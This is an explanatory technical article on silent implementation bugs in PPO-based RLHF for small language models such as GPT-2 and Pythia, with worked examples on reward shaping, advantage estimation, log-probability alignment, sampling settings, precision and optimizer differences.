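# Implementation pitfalls in PPO-based RLHF for small language models

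## What a small PPO-based RLHF program computes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any finished response with a single number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives.

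A small version of PPO-based RLHF fits on one graphics card, and writing it from scratch has become a common exercise for people who want to do machine learning or AI safety research. The program is short, but it is easy to get wrong without seeing an error message.

A typical exercise replaces the human labelers with a sentiment classifier, a small network already trained on movie reviews. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, receives the four-token prompt "This movie was really" (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adds 20 more tokens. The classifier reads the whole text and returns the probability that it is positive, which serves as the score. If training works, GPT-2 learns to write positive reviews that still read like English.

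The exercise derives from a test that Ziegler and colleagues ran before they paid for human labels. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds of "positive" as the reward. Because they knew the reward function exactly, they could calculate the best possible policy at a given distance from the original model and see how close PPO came to it, a comparison that few later RLHF experiments allow so cleanly.

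### The loop

One round of training goes like this:

1. The model in training, called the policy, continues the prompt many times, say 128.
2. The classifier gives each finished text its score.
3. The program runs the same texts through the policy again, and through a frozen copy of GPT-2 as it was before training, the reference policy. For every sampled token it records the logarithm of the probability that each model gave it.
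4. It combines the scores and the log-probabilities into a reward for every token.
5. It works out each token's advantage: how much better things turned out after that token than a learned prediction had led one to expect.
6. It takes several gradient steps that make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, within a limit on how far any probability may move.
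7. It discards the batch and samples a new one from the changed policy.

A rollout is the stored batch, including everything computed at sampling time. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses in batches of 1,024 and took four gradient steps per batch, for a total of about 1,950 rounds and 7,800 steps.

### Four models, or three and a small layer

The loop uses a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a value model, which makes the predictions in step 5. Training changes the policy and the value model, while the other two stay frozen.

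At full scale, each of the four models is a large language model. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 4* of his 2026 course on RLHF, counts about 14 gigabytes for each 7-billion-parameter model, or 56 gigabytes in total before any memory for gradients. GPT-2 small needs about half a gigabyte per copy, so memory is rarely a problem for students. Most small programs still leave out the separate value model and attach a value head to the policy instead. The value head is one small layer that reads the network's internal state at each token and outputs a number. GPT-2 small represents each position as 768 numbers, so a plain linear head adds 769 parameters. A single forward pass then produces both next-token probabilities and values.

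When the policy and value function share weights, errors in the value predictions send gradients through the weights used to generate text. OpenAI's second RLHF paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used a value network with completely separate parameters because value updates could otherwise partially destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

### From one score to a reward per token

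What the program should maximize, averaged over prompts and responses, is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, Ziegler and colleagues write

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the score, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses sampled from the policy, the log term equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Without the penalty, a sentiment reward would drive the policy to produce incoherent text, because the classifier was trained on real reviews and its score for a string like "great great great" means little.

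PPO works token by token, so the program has to spread $R$ over the response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which makes the penalty easy to divide. The score cannot be divided in this way. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets it out, every token carries its own share of the penalty and the last token alone receives the score:

$$r_t = -\beta \left[ \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) \right] + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

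where $s_t$ is the prompt plus all response tokens before $y_t$.

Suppose that partway through training the policy writes three tokens, "fun to watch", and the classifier returns 0.9. The policy gave the tokens log-probabilities of −3.0, −0.5 and −1.0, and the reference policy gave them −3.4, −0.4 and −1.2, so the differences are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are −0.04, 0.01 and 0.88. Their sum is 0.85, which equals $R = 0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.5$. An assertion that the rewards sum to $R$ is worth adding to the code.

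### Advantages

A score of 0.9 is good news only if the policy was heading for less. The value head supplies the expectation: $V(s_t)$ is its prediction, before token $t$, of all the reward still to come. Comparing neighboring predictions gives a one-step prediction error for every token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with $V$ set to zero after the last token, where no reward remains. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots, adds up these errors from each token onward, with weights that shrink:

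$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. RLHF programs set it to 1 because the goal is to improve the whole response rather than its early tokens, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The factor $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage relies on the value head. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the single error $\delta_t$, which has little noise but inherits every mistake in $V$. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the reward received from token $t$ on, minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is noisy but stays unbiased however bad the value head is. $\lambda$ is usually set to 0.95.

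Suppose the value head predicted 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 before the three tokens. The errors are then 0.06, 0.06 and 0.13. Computed from the last token backward, the advantages are 0.13 for "watch", 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.13 = 0.184 for "to", and 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.184 = 0.234 for "fun". All three tokens become more likely, and "fun" gets the largest increase.

In a 20-token response, the last error counts toward the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.95^19, or about 0.38. The first token gets the rest of its credit for a good ending through the value head's predictions, so a program with a broken value head can still learn, but its learning is slow and skewed.

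### The clipped update

Sampling text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each rollout. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. The policy ratio corrects for the mismatch:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at sampling time. In code it is the exponential of a difference between two log-probabilities. Before the first step on a rollout it equals 1 for every token. The loss to minimize is

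$$L^{\text{policy}} = -\,\text{mean}_t \, \min\!\left( \rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t \right)$$

with $\varepsilon$ usually 0.2. The minimum is easiest to understand from a case. Say one update raises the log-probability of "fun" from −3.0 to −2.8. The ratio is now 1.22, above the ceiling of 1.2, and the advantage is positive. The clipped term is the smaller of the two, it no longer depends on the policy, and its gradient is zero: this token has moved far enough for one rollout. Had the advantage been negative, the unclipped term would have been the smaller one, and the gradient would have gone on pushing the probability back down. Clipping stops a token only when it has already moved in the profitable direction.

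Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with results scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The robots used tiny networks, so the figures can't be applied to GPT-2, but the reason for clipping still holds, at least for programs that reuse a rollout. Lambert notes that if a program makes only one pass over each rollout and doesn't split it into smaller batches, the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect.

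Meanwhile the value head learns by regression. Its target at each token is the advantage plus the old prediction, $G_t = A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, and its loss is

$$L^{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}_t \left( V(s_t) - G_t \right)^2$$

For "fun" the target is 0.234 + 0.6 = 0.834, so the value head should raise its prediction of 0.6. Many programs also clip this loss to keep new predictions near the old ones. The total loss is $L^{\text{policy}} + c_1 L^{\text{value}}$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues also allowed for a bonus for randomness, which RLHF programs often drop because the KL penalty already encourages it.

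Published values of $c_1$ vary: Lambert gives 0.5 to 1.0 as typical, while a 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work used 0.1. The choice matters most when the value head is attached to the policy network, because both losses then update the same weights. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues call the coefficient irrelevant when the policy and value networks are separate.

### What stays frozen, and what changes

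Most of the bookkeeping is tracking which values were saved at sampling time and which are current. In the table, $B$ is the number of responses and $L$ is the combined length of prompt and response, which are 128 and 24 in the running example. The completion mask marks the positions that hold generated tokens.

| Quantity | Shape | When the program computes it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
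| Token IDs | (B, L) | At rollout | Every forward pass |
| Completion mask | (B, L) | At rollout | Every sum and average |
| Old log-probabilities | (B, L) | At rollout | KL penalty; bottom of the policy ratio |
| Reference log-probabilities | (B, L) | At rollout | KL penalty |
| Old values | (B, L) | At rollout | Advantages, value targets, value clipping |
| Scores | (B,) | At rollout | Reward of the last token |
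| Per-token rewards | (B, L) | Once, after scoring | Advantages |
| Advantages and value targets | (B, L) | Once, before the updates | The two losses |
| Current log-probabilities | (B, L) | At every update | Top of the policy ratio |
| Current values | (B, L) | At every update | Value loss |

Gradients flow only through the last two rows. Everything above them is constant during the updates, so PyTorch code has to detach those tensors from the gradient computation.

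The shapes in the table are slightly simplified. A language model's output at each position predicts the next token, so 24 tokens give 23 log-probabilities, and many programs keep only the 20 response positions. The model's raw output is far larger than anything in the table because it holds one number for each of GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens at every position. For this batch, that is about 154 million numbers, or about 620 megabytes. Keeping only the values for the sampled tokens reduces this to about 3,000 numbers.

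### Where the practical knowledge comes from

None of the papers that introduced these formulas gives enough detail to write a working program. The missing details were in code. OpenAI released some of that code with the 2019 paper, in a version that ran only on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and more for the 2020 summarization work. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reimplemented the 2019 program in PyTorch and obtained nearly identical learning curves on its style tasks. The comparison required running the original program, which by then worked on only one configuration of eight older graphics cards.

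Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, did the same for the summarization work. They used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, ran four random seeds, and listed more than 20 implementation details. ARENA, a course for future AI safety engineers, also has exercises for learners. Students have published accounts of their runs, including failed ones. Lambert's course and book cover the same material with short, readable code.

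These sources agree on a lot, partly because they are not independent. Shengyi Huang is the first author of both reproductions, and the PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library is based on the second. The trainer's defaults include the same four passes per rollout, $\beta = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and $c_1 = 0.1$, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page. Finding these numbers in all three places is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. It is still decent evidence, because Hugging Face used the trainer with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia to raise the share of summaries that a GPT-4o mini judge preferred from 33.0% before PPO to 64.7% after.

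### PPO in 2026

PPO is no longer the default choice. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each response's score with those of the others, which removes the need for a value model, GAE and a value loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the human comparisons without sampling responses. *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face's announcement of a March release, lists trainers for DPO, RLOO and GRPO among the stable parts of the library. It does not list PPO there, and the trainer list in Hugging Face's *TRL* overview marks PPO as experimental, meaning its interface may change at any time.

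TRL's current PPO trainer takes the policy, reference, reward and value models as separate arguments, whereas the version in Hugging Face's older *TRL documentation* took a single wrapped model to optimize. Code from an old tutorial will therefore usually crash, which is better than failing silently. Researchers still use PPO as a baseline on small models. For example, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared its new method with TRL's PPO, using default settings, on Pythia-1B. PPO also has more parts than its successors, so there are more places where a mistake can go unnoticed.

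### Why the mistakes are silent

Lambert tells his students that the hardest bugs are "silent implementation mistakes", not errors in the mathematics. In supervised learning, the model is compared with correct answers, so a falling loss on new examples is evidence that it is learning. PPO instead relies on rewards and advantages computed by the student's own code. If that code produces an array with the right shape but the wrong values, training still runs, and the optimizer increases whatever those values measure.

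The loss doesn't help distinguish a healthy run from a broken one. Most programs rescale the advantages of each batch to have mean zero, and every ratio is 1 at the first update on a rollout. In the running example, the policy loss therefore starts at zero on every rollout in both kinds of run.

The student might add scores of shape (B, 1) to KL penalties that have shape (B, 20) after the prompt is removed. PyTorch then broadcasts the scores, giving every token the full score. In the three-token example, the rewards now sum to 2.65 instead of 0.85. The code runs without an error, and the average score will probably still climb because positive reviews still receive higher rewards than negative ones. But for the first token of a 20-token response, the score now counts 20 times against an unchanged penalty, as if $\beta$ had been divided by 20.

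Written explanations have the same weakness. Hugging Face's 2023 post gives the KL part of the reward as $\beta$ times the log-probability difference, without the minus sign, so a reader who copies the line will reward the policy for diverging from the reference model. In *Understanding PPO for LLMs*, a clear set of learner's notes, Wan works through GAE by hand and at one step writes 0.580 instead of the 0.280 computed on the previous line. After a second error of the same kind, the first token's advantage comes out at 0.882 instead of about 0.429, though every intermediate number looks reasonable.

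Correct code can also produce a bad model, and the metrics then look even better. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85 from their starting model and reached a higher $R$ than the other runs. The authors point out that nothing was wrong with these runs as optimization. But the policy had begun to omit the spaces between words, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred its summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

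## Generation settings, log-probabilities and the policy ratio

The policy ratio must equal 1 for every token before the first update on a new rollout. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a catalogue of the details in OpenAI's PPO code for games and robots, recommends checking this on the first minibatch of the first pass. Any other value means that the recomputed probabilities don't match the ones used for sampling.

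The check takes two lines:

```python
ratio = (new_logp - old_logp).exp()
print("largest deviation:", (ratio - 1).abs().max().item())
```

The check should cover only response tokens, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the result should be far below 0.001. As Lambert points out, the update on the first minibatch changes the policy, so later minibatches in the same pass have ratios other than 1 even in a correct program. If the program splits each minibatch into smaller pieces to save memory, it updates the weights only after the last piece, so every piece of the first minibatch should pass.

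The largest deviation is a better thing to print than the average. Hugging Face's PPO trainer logs the mean ratio, with the advice that it should float around 1.0 and that a value like 2.0 or 0.1 means the updates are too drastic. For that purpose the mean works. It is nearly blind to scoring mistakes, though. Suppose the sampler draws tokens with probabilities $q$, which the program stores correctly, and the update then scores them with wrong probabilities $p$. The expected ratio is

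$$\sum_v q_v \cdot \frac{p_v}{q_v} = \sum_v p_v = 1$$

however wrong $p$ is. The trainer also logs the variance of the ratio, which does respond.

Even the largest deviation of the ratio from 1 doesn't reveal a scoring mistake that the program makes in the same way at rollout and at update, because the mistake cancels out and the ratio is 1. Finding such a mistake requires comparing the log-probabilities that the program computes with those of the distribution that drew the tokens. In Hugging Face's `transformers` library, the `generate` method can return the processed logits behind each sampled token, and a log-softmax of these gives the log-probabilities for the comparison.

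### Shift and gather

Because the logits at each position predict the next token, the program has to look up each token one position earlier. Huang and colleagues use a four-token example in their 2023 reproduction: GPT-2's tokenizer turns "usually, he would" into the IDs 23073, 11, 339 and 561. If "usually" is the prompt, the other three tokens are the response, and the lookup works like this:

| Position | Token at this position | Token to look up in the logits here | Log-probability |
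|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "usually" | "," | −3.32 |
| 2 | "," | " he" | −5.00 |
| 3 | " he" | " would" | −3.87 |
| 4 | " would" | none: the text has ended | – |

In code, the program drops the logits at the last position and the ID of the first token, and then picks one number out of 50,257 at each remaining position:

```python
def score(model, ids, T):
    z = model(ids).logits[:, :-1].float() / T
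    nxt = ids[:, 1:, None]
    return z.log_softmax(-1).gather(-1, nxt)[..., 0]
```

Lambert warns against computing a softmax and then taking its logarithm, rather than using log-softmax directly, because very small probabilities lose precision in the softmax and the logarithm magnifies the error. The policy ratio has one value per sampled token, not one per vocabulary entry, a point of confusion that came up among the student questions in Lambert (2026), *Q&A 1*.

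Without the shift, the lookup at " he" returns the probability that a second " he" comes next. The code runs, and the ratio is 1 because both phases make the same wrong lookup. Training then rewards repetition, because a positive advantage for "great" raises the probability of "great" after "great". In the sentiment exercise, the result looks like a policy that has learned to exploit the classifier, so a student may well spend days adjusting $\beta$ instead of adding the missing `[:, :-1]`.

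A quick check can rule this out. If `transformers` receives a text's token IDs as labels, it does the shift itself and returns the mean negative log-probability as a loss. At temperature 1, that loss should match the same mean computed from the student's own numbers, which is about 4.06 for the four-token example.

The completion mask must shift with the tokens. In the movie exercise, the mask has 24 entries (four zeros, then twenty ones) but there are only 23 log-probabilities, so the correct fix is to drop the mask's first entry. Dropping the last entry gives an array of the same length, but it excludes the first generated token and, in any response that stops early, includes the token after the response ends.

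Another mistake is to omit the mask, which includes the prompt in the policy loss. Lambert lists this among the common silent bugs because the gradient then includes tokens that the policy didn't choose. The harm depends on the task, so code that does tolerably well on movie reviews can fail on summaries. In the movie exercise, 3 of the 23 scored tokens belong to the prompt. In the 2024 summarization reproduction, Huang and colleagues padded prompts to 512 tokens and sampled 53 more, so up to 511 of 564 scored positions would be prompt.

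### Temperature

The sampler divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Huang and colleagues sampled summaries at $T = 0.7$, which is also the default in Hugging Face's PPO trainer, so anyone who copies these settings has to account for temperature.

The rule is that if the sampler divides by $T$, every log-probability in the program must come from logits divided by $T$ as well: the policy's at rollout, the reference policy's at rollout, and the policy's at each update. It is easy to add the division to the rollout function and overlook the update, which usually lives in another part of the program. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A with logit 2 and B with logit 0:

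| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at $T = 0.7$ | 0.946 | 0.054 |
| Probability at $T = 1$ | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Initial ratio if only the rollout divides by 0.7 | 0.93 | 2.19 |
| Initial ratio if only the update divides by 0.7 | 1.07 | 0.46 |

Mismatched scaling distorts the updates to the rare token, B. With scaling only at rollout, B's ratio starts at 2.19, already above the clipping ceiling of 1.2. If B turned out better than expected, clipping sets its gradient to zero. If B turned out worse, clipping doesn't apply, and the downward push is 2.19 times as strong as it should be. Unusual choices can therefore only lose probability, and the policy narrows from the first update on. With scaling only at the update, the program instead never penalizes B and reinforces it at less than half strength. The mean ratio is of little use to the student in either case. In the rollout-only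 case, its expected value is exactly 1, since 0.946 × 0.93 and 0.054 × 2.19 add up to 1.

If the program omits the division everywhere, the ratio test passes, but the tokens still come from the sharper distribution. When both tokens are equally good, they have the same average advantage, and the expected policy gradient is that advantage times the average gradient of the log-probability. With respect to the logits, this average gradient is $q - p$, where $q$ is the distribution that drew the tokens and $p$ the one that scored them. The difference is zero if the program samples and scores with the same distribution, but here it is 0.065 for A and −0.065 for B. If the average advantage is positive, the update therefore makes A more likely, although A is no better than B.

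Li, Zhou and Lan (*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) call this term the drift. They study it in programs that sample text with separate software, but the algebra is the same when the code leaves the sampling temperature out of the log-probability calculation. A good value head limits the drift by keeping the average advantage at each position near zero, but the value head isn't good yet early in training.

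The published evidence on temperature is thin. In the 2023 reproduction, Huang and colleagues report that in "an informal test" without the scaling, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated, but they give no figures. The drift is a plausible cause because it keeps moving the policy away from its starting point even when there is nothing to learn.

If a program scales the policy's logits but not the reference policy's, the KL divergence will be above zero before training, when it should be zero. In the two-token example, it starts at about 0.025 per token, or 0.5 over a 20-token response.

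A student with no reason to use 0.7 can remove the problem by setting $T = 1$. Otherwise, the safest design is for all three calls to share one scoring function that takes the temperature as an argument.

### Top-k and top-p

Samplers often exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Top-k sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, as in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.generate.sampling*, where a $k$ of zero or less removes no tokens. The softmax then redistributes the excluded tokens' probability among those that remain.

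If the kept tokens have a combined probability $M$ under the full distribution, the sampler draws each kept token $v$ with probability $p_v / M$. The scoring function uses the full distribution, so it returns $\log p_v$, which is too low by $-\log M$. With a top-p setting of 0.9, $M$ is at least 0.9, so the error is at most 0.105 per token, or 2.1 over 20 tokens. The error is the same in both phases, so the ratio is 1.

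The drift also appears here. A token outside the cut has $q_v = 0$, and the average push on its logit is $-p_v$ times the advantage. If advantages at that position are positive on average, the policy's probability falls for tokens it has never sampled. The mismatch also distorts the KL estimate, which can become negative.

Fixing this by scoring under the truncated distribution creates a new problem, because the set of kept tokens depends on the policy, which changes during the updates. A token that was among the top 50 at rollout may rank 51st two steps later, which makes its log-probability minus infinity and its ratio 0. To avoid this, the program would have to store the kept set for every position of every response.

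According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's 2019 code avoided the issue by setting `top_k=0` and `top_p=1.0`, so that it sampled from the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues do the same in their experiments and also keep the temperature at 1. They say that if the sampler does truncate, it must return probabilities from the distribution it drew from.

Plain sampling takes some care in modern libraries. `transformers` has long defaulted to a top-k of 50, and a model can bring its own settings in `generation_config.json`. A Hugging Face forum thread, *Llama-2 generation_config top_p=0.6*, describes one such file that set the temperature to 0.9 and top-p to 0.6, while the example code from Llama's developers used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. The poster suspected that someone had swapped the two numbers. A student who loads such a model and passes only a temperature would still be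 sampling with a top-p of 0.6, and each log-probability could be off by as much as 0.51.

Passing a setting explicitly doesn't always work either. Huang and colleagues tried to switch off the model's stopping token by passing a configuration with that field set to `None`, but the model's own configuration overrode it, and they had to change the field on the model itself. Before the first long run, it helps to print the settings that `generate` ends up with and compare the returned logits with the raw ones once.

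Plain sampling occasionally picks a very odd word, which makes GPT-2's responses look worse and tempts students to turn top-k back on. Top-k does no harm in samples that a person will read, but rollouts have to include the odd words because the policy learns to avoid them by receiving low scores for them.

### Dropout and stale log-probabilities

Dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting in supervised training, switches off a random part of the network at each forward pass. Hugging Face's GPT-2 drops 10% of activations at several points in training mode, so two passes over the same text give different log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues disabled dropout in their 2024 reproduction because it makes the KL penalty unreliable and means the policy ratios in the first pass are not 1. Ziegler and colleagues had also trained their policies without dropout.

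People usually get this wrong by calling `model.train()` out of habit before the updates. In PyTorch, that call mainly switches on dropout and similar layers. `model.eval()` switches them off but leaves gradients intact, so a PPO program can stay in evaluation mode for the whole run, including the updates.

Scoring the same batch twice is an easy way to tell dropout from a temperature error. Dropout makes the ratios vary randomly between passes, while a temperature error gives the same ratios every time, with the largest deviations on unlikely tokens.

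Log-probabilities can also be out of date, and this happens in three ways.

- If the update uses the stored log-probabilities where it should compute new ones, the ratio is 1 forever. Lambert lists this bug with its symptom, that clipping never activates. Since the stored numbers carry no gradient, the policy loss then has no effect at all. With a shared network, the value loss still changes the policy's weights, so the text may change and give the impression that something is being learned.
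- If the program refreshes the stored values at every step, the ratio is also always 1, but gradients do flow. Each step is a reasonable one. What is missing is the limit on how far four passes can take the policy.
- If the stored values belong to the previous rollout, the program compares the probabilities of two different texts. The arrays have the same shape, so nothing crashes, and the ratios can easily range from 0.01 to 100.

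A complete test therefore has two halves. Before the first step on a rollout every ratio is 1, and after it some are not.

### Rounding

Many training scripts use bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that halves memory use but keeps only about eight significant binary digits. This causes large rounding errors for GPT-2 because its logits are large negative numbers. For magnitudes between 64 and 128, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.5. In an example from Huang and colleagues, two neighboring logits are −111.30 and −110.94. BF16 rounds them to −111.5 and −111.0, which widens the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.5. Rounding can shift a single logit in this range by up to 0.25, which changes that token's odds by a factor of up to 1.28. The `.float()` in the scoring function prevents further losses in the softmax but can't restore precision already lost in the network's last layer.

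If both phases round in the same way, the ratio is still 1. It moves away from 1 when one phase runs in BF16 and the other in 32-bit, or when the two phases use different batch sizes. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) attributes the batch-size effect to the GPU, which may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch is larger, and in finite precision the order affects the result.

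BF16 is still usable. The 2024 reproduction trained its Pythia models in BF16 mixed precision, and the larger ones did well. But GPT-2 small fits into memory several times over at 32 bits, so BF16 gives a student little benefit and makes the ratio test less reliable. It makes sense to get the program right in 32-bit first and switch later.

### When a separate engine writes the text

Sampling is slow, so larger projects run it on an inference engine such as vLLM, which is built to generate text quickly. The engine loads the same weights as the training code but computes with different routines. In a vLLM forum thread, *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*, a user ran the same model at the same precision in Transformers and vLLM and got different text, even with random sampling off in both.

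A student who calls `generate` on the same PyTorch model that they train mostly avoids this problem. It arises, even on a single GPU, when they switch to a faster generation engine such as vLLM. Hugging Face's PPO trainer has no setting for vLLM, but an example for the GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's documentation sets `use_vllm=True`.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused ratios. The update ratio is the policy ratio that PPO clips, with both probabilities computed by the training code. The mismatch ratio is the training code's probability at rollout divided by the inference engine's, with identical weights. The mismatch ratio should always be 1, but standard PPO does not check it.

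How far the mismatch ratio strays from 1 depends on the model. Yu and colleagues find small, bounded differences in an ordinary dense network, about what BF16 rounding would produce. GPT-2 and Pythia are also dense. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, have rare but very large differences, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to another subnetwork. Differences also occur mostly on unlikely tokens. If the two programs disagree by $\epsilon$ in the log odds of a token that the training code gives probability $p$, the mismatch ratio is $1 + (1-p)(e^{\epsilon} - 1)$. An $\epsilon$ of 0.5 raises the ratio by less than 1% when $p$ is 0.99, and by 58% when $p$ is 0.1.

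It is less settled whether such small gaps matter for a dense model. Li and colleagues measured them on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. With a BF16 engine, the gap was below 0.001 per token, and they treat that setup as properly on-policy. With an engine that rounds weights to 8 bits, the gap was about 0.02, which did harm within 40 training steps on an arithmetic puzzle. The 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 26.4% accuracy with an uncorrected policy gradient, compared with 46.5% when sampling in BF16. Weighting each token by its mismatch ratio, capped at 2, raised accuracy to 43.2%.

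*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports more serious harm from the mismatch. It compares vLLM with an engine whose log-probabilities match the training code bit for bit, so the mismatch is the only difference between the runs. On Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 with the exact engine. With vLLM, it fell from 0.87 to around 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665.

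The two results are compatible. The average mismatch can be 0.001 even if a few tokens have much larger ones, and in the second set of experiments some individual log-probabilities were off by nearly 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The training runs also differ in length by a factor of about 40, and a mismatch with no visible effect over 40 steps may add up over 1,600. The shorter experiment is the closer guide for a student whose run lasts a few hundred steps.

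When an engine generates the samples, the training code can score the text again to get the denominator of the policy ratio, or the program can use the log-probabilities that the engine reported. Scoring again makes the initial ratio exactly 1 whatever the engine did, so the ratio test passes even when the engine and the training code disagree. The collapsed GRPO run rescored its samples, and its usual KL estimates stayed close to those of the healthy run for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Using the engine's log-probabilities makes the mismatch visible in the ratio, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. In the first ten steps of a related run on school math problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the sign of their advantage, compared with none when the exact engine was used.

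A far more damaging mistake is forgetting to copy the new weights to the engine after an update. Li and colleagues did this deliberately to model systems in which sampling lags behind training, keeping the initial weights in the engine for all 40 steps. The uncorrected policy gradient ended at 0.2% accuracy, down from 8.2% before training. PPO's clipped loss ended at 0.0%, because these runs computed the ratio's denominator with the training code just before each batch, so clipping limited only how far the policy moved within a batch. The ratio test passes in this setup, but printing the average gap between the engine's log-probabilities and the training code's would expose the fault within a few steps, since the gap grows with every update.

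For runs that need an engine, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes FP16, an older 16-bit format whose rounding steps are eight times finer than those of BF16. Another remedy is to cap the weights, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. A 20-token exercise with GPT-2 is best run without an engine.

### How far the first steps go

A program can pass every test so far and still move too far in its first updates. The 2023 reproduction ran into this with Adam, the optimizer that most language-model training uses. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Both start at zero, so after $t$ steps Adam corrects them by dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are usually 0.9 and 0.999 (they have nothing to do with the KL coefficient). The step in PyTorch, for learning rate $\alpha$,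 is

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{m/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v/(1-\beta_2^t)} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$, unrelated to the clipping range, prevents division by zero. Multiplying the top and bottom by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ gives

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

TensorFlow, which OpenAI's 2019 program used, computes the same expression with a plain $\varepsilon$ at the end, so the two libraries differ in that term by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. This factor is 0.032 at the first step, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000, and it continues to approach 1 after that.

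The $\varepsilon$ term matters for weights with small gradients. At the first step, a weight with gradient $g$ moves by $\alpha\,|g|/(|g|+\varepsilon)$ in PyTorch and by $\alpha\,|g|/(|g|+31.6\,\varepsilon)$ in TensorFlow. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a gradient of $10^{-4}$, PyTorch takes 91% of a full step and TensorFlow takes 24%. With a gradient of $10^{-5}$, PyTorch takes 50% and TensorFlow 3%. PyTorch therefore takes much larger steps on many weights with small gradients, at a time when a new value head makes those gradients especially noisy.

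To isolate the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, responses and rewards of OpenAI's program and replayed them in their own. After two epochs of training on the same data, the policies had moved this far:

| | OpenAI's program (TensorFlow Adam) | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam, rewritten in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
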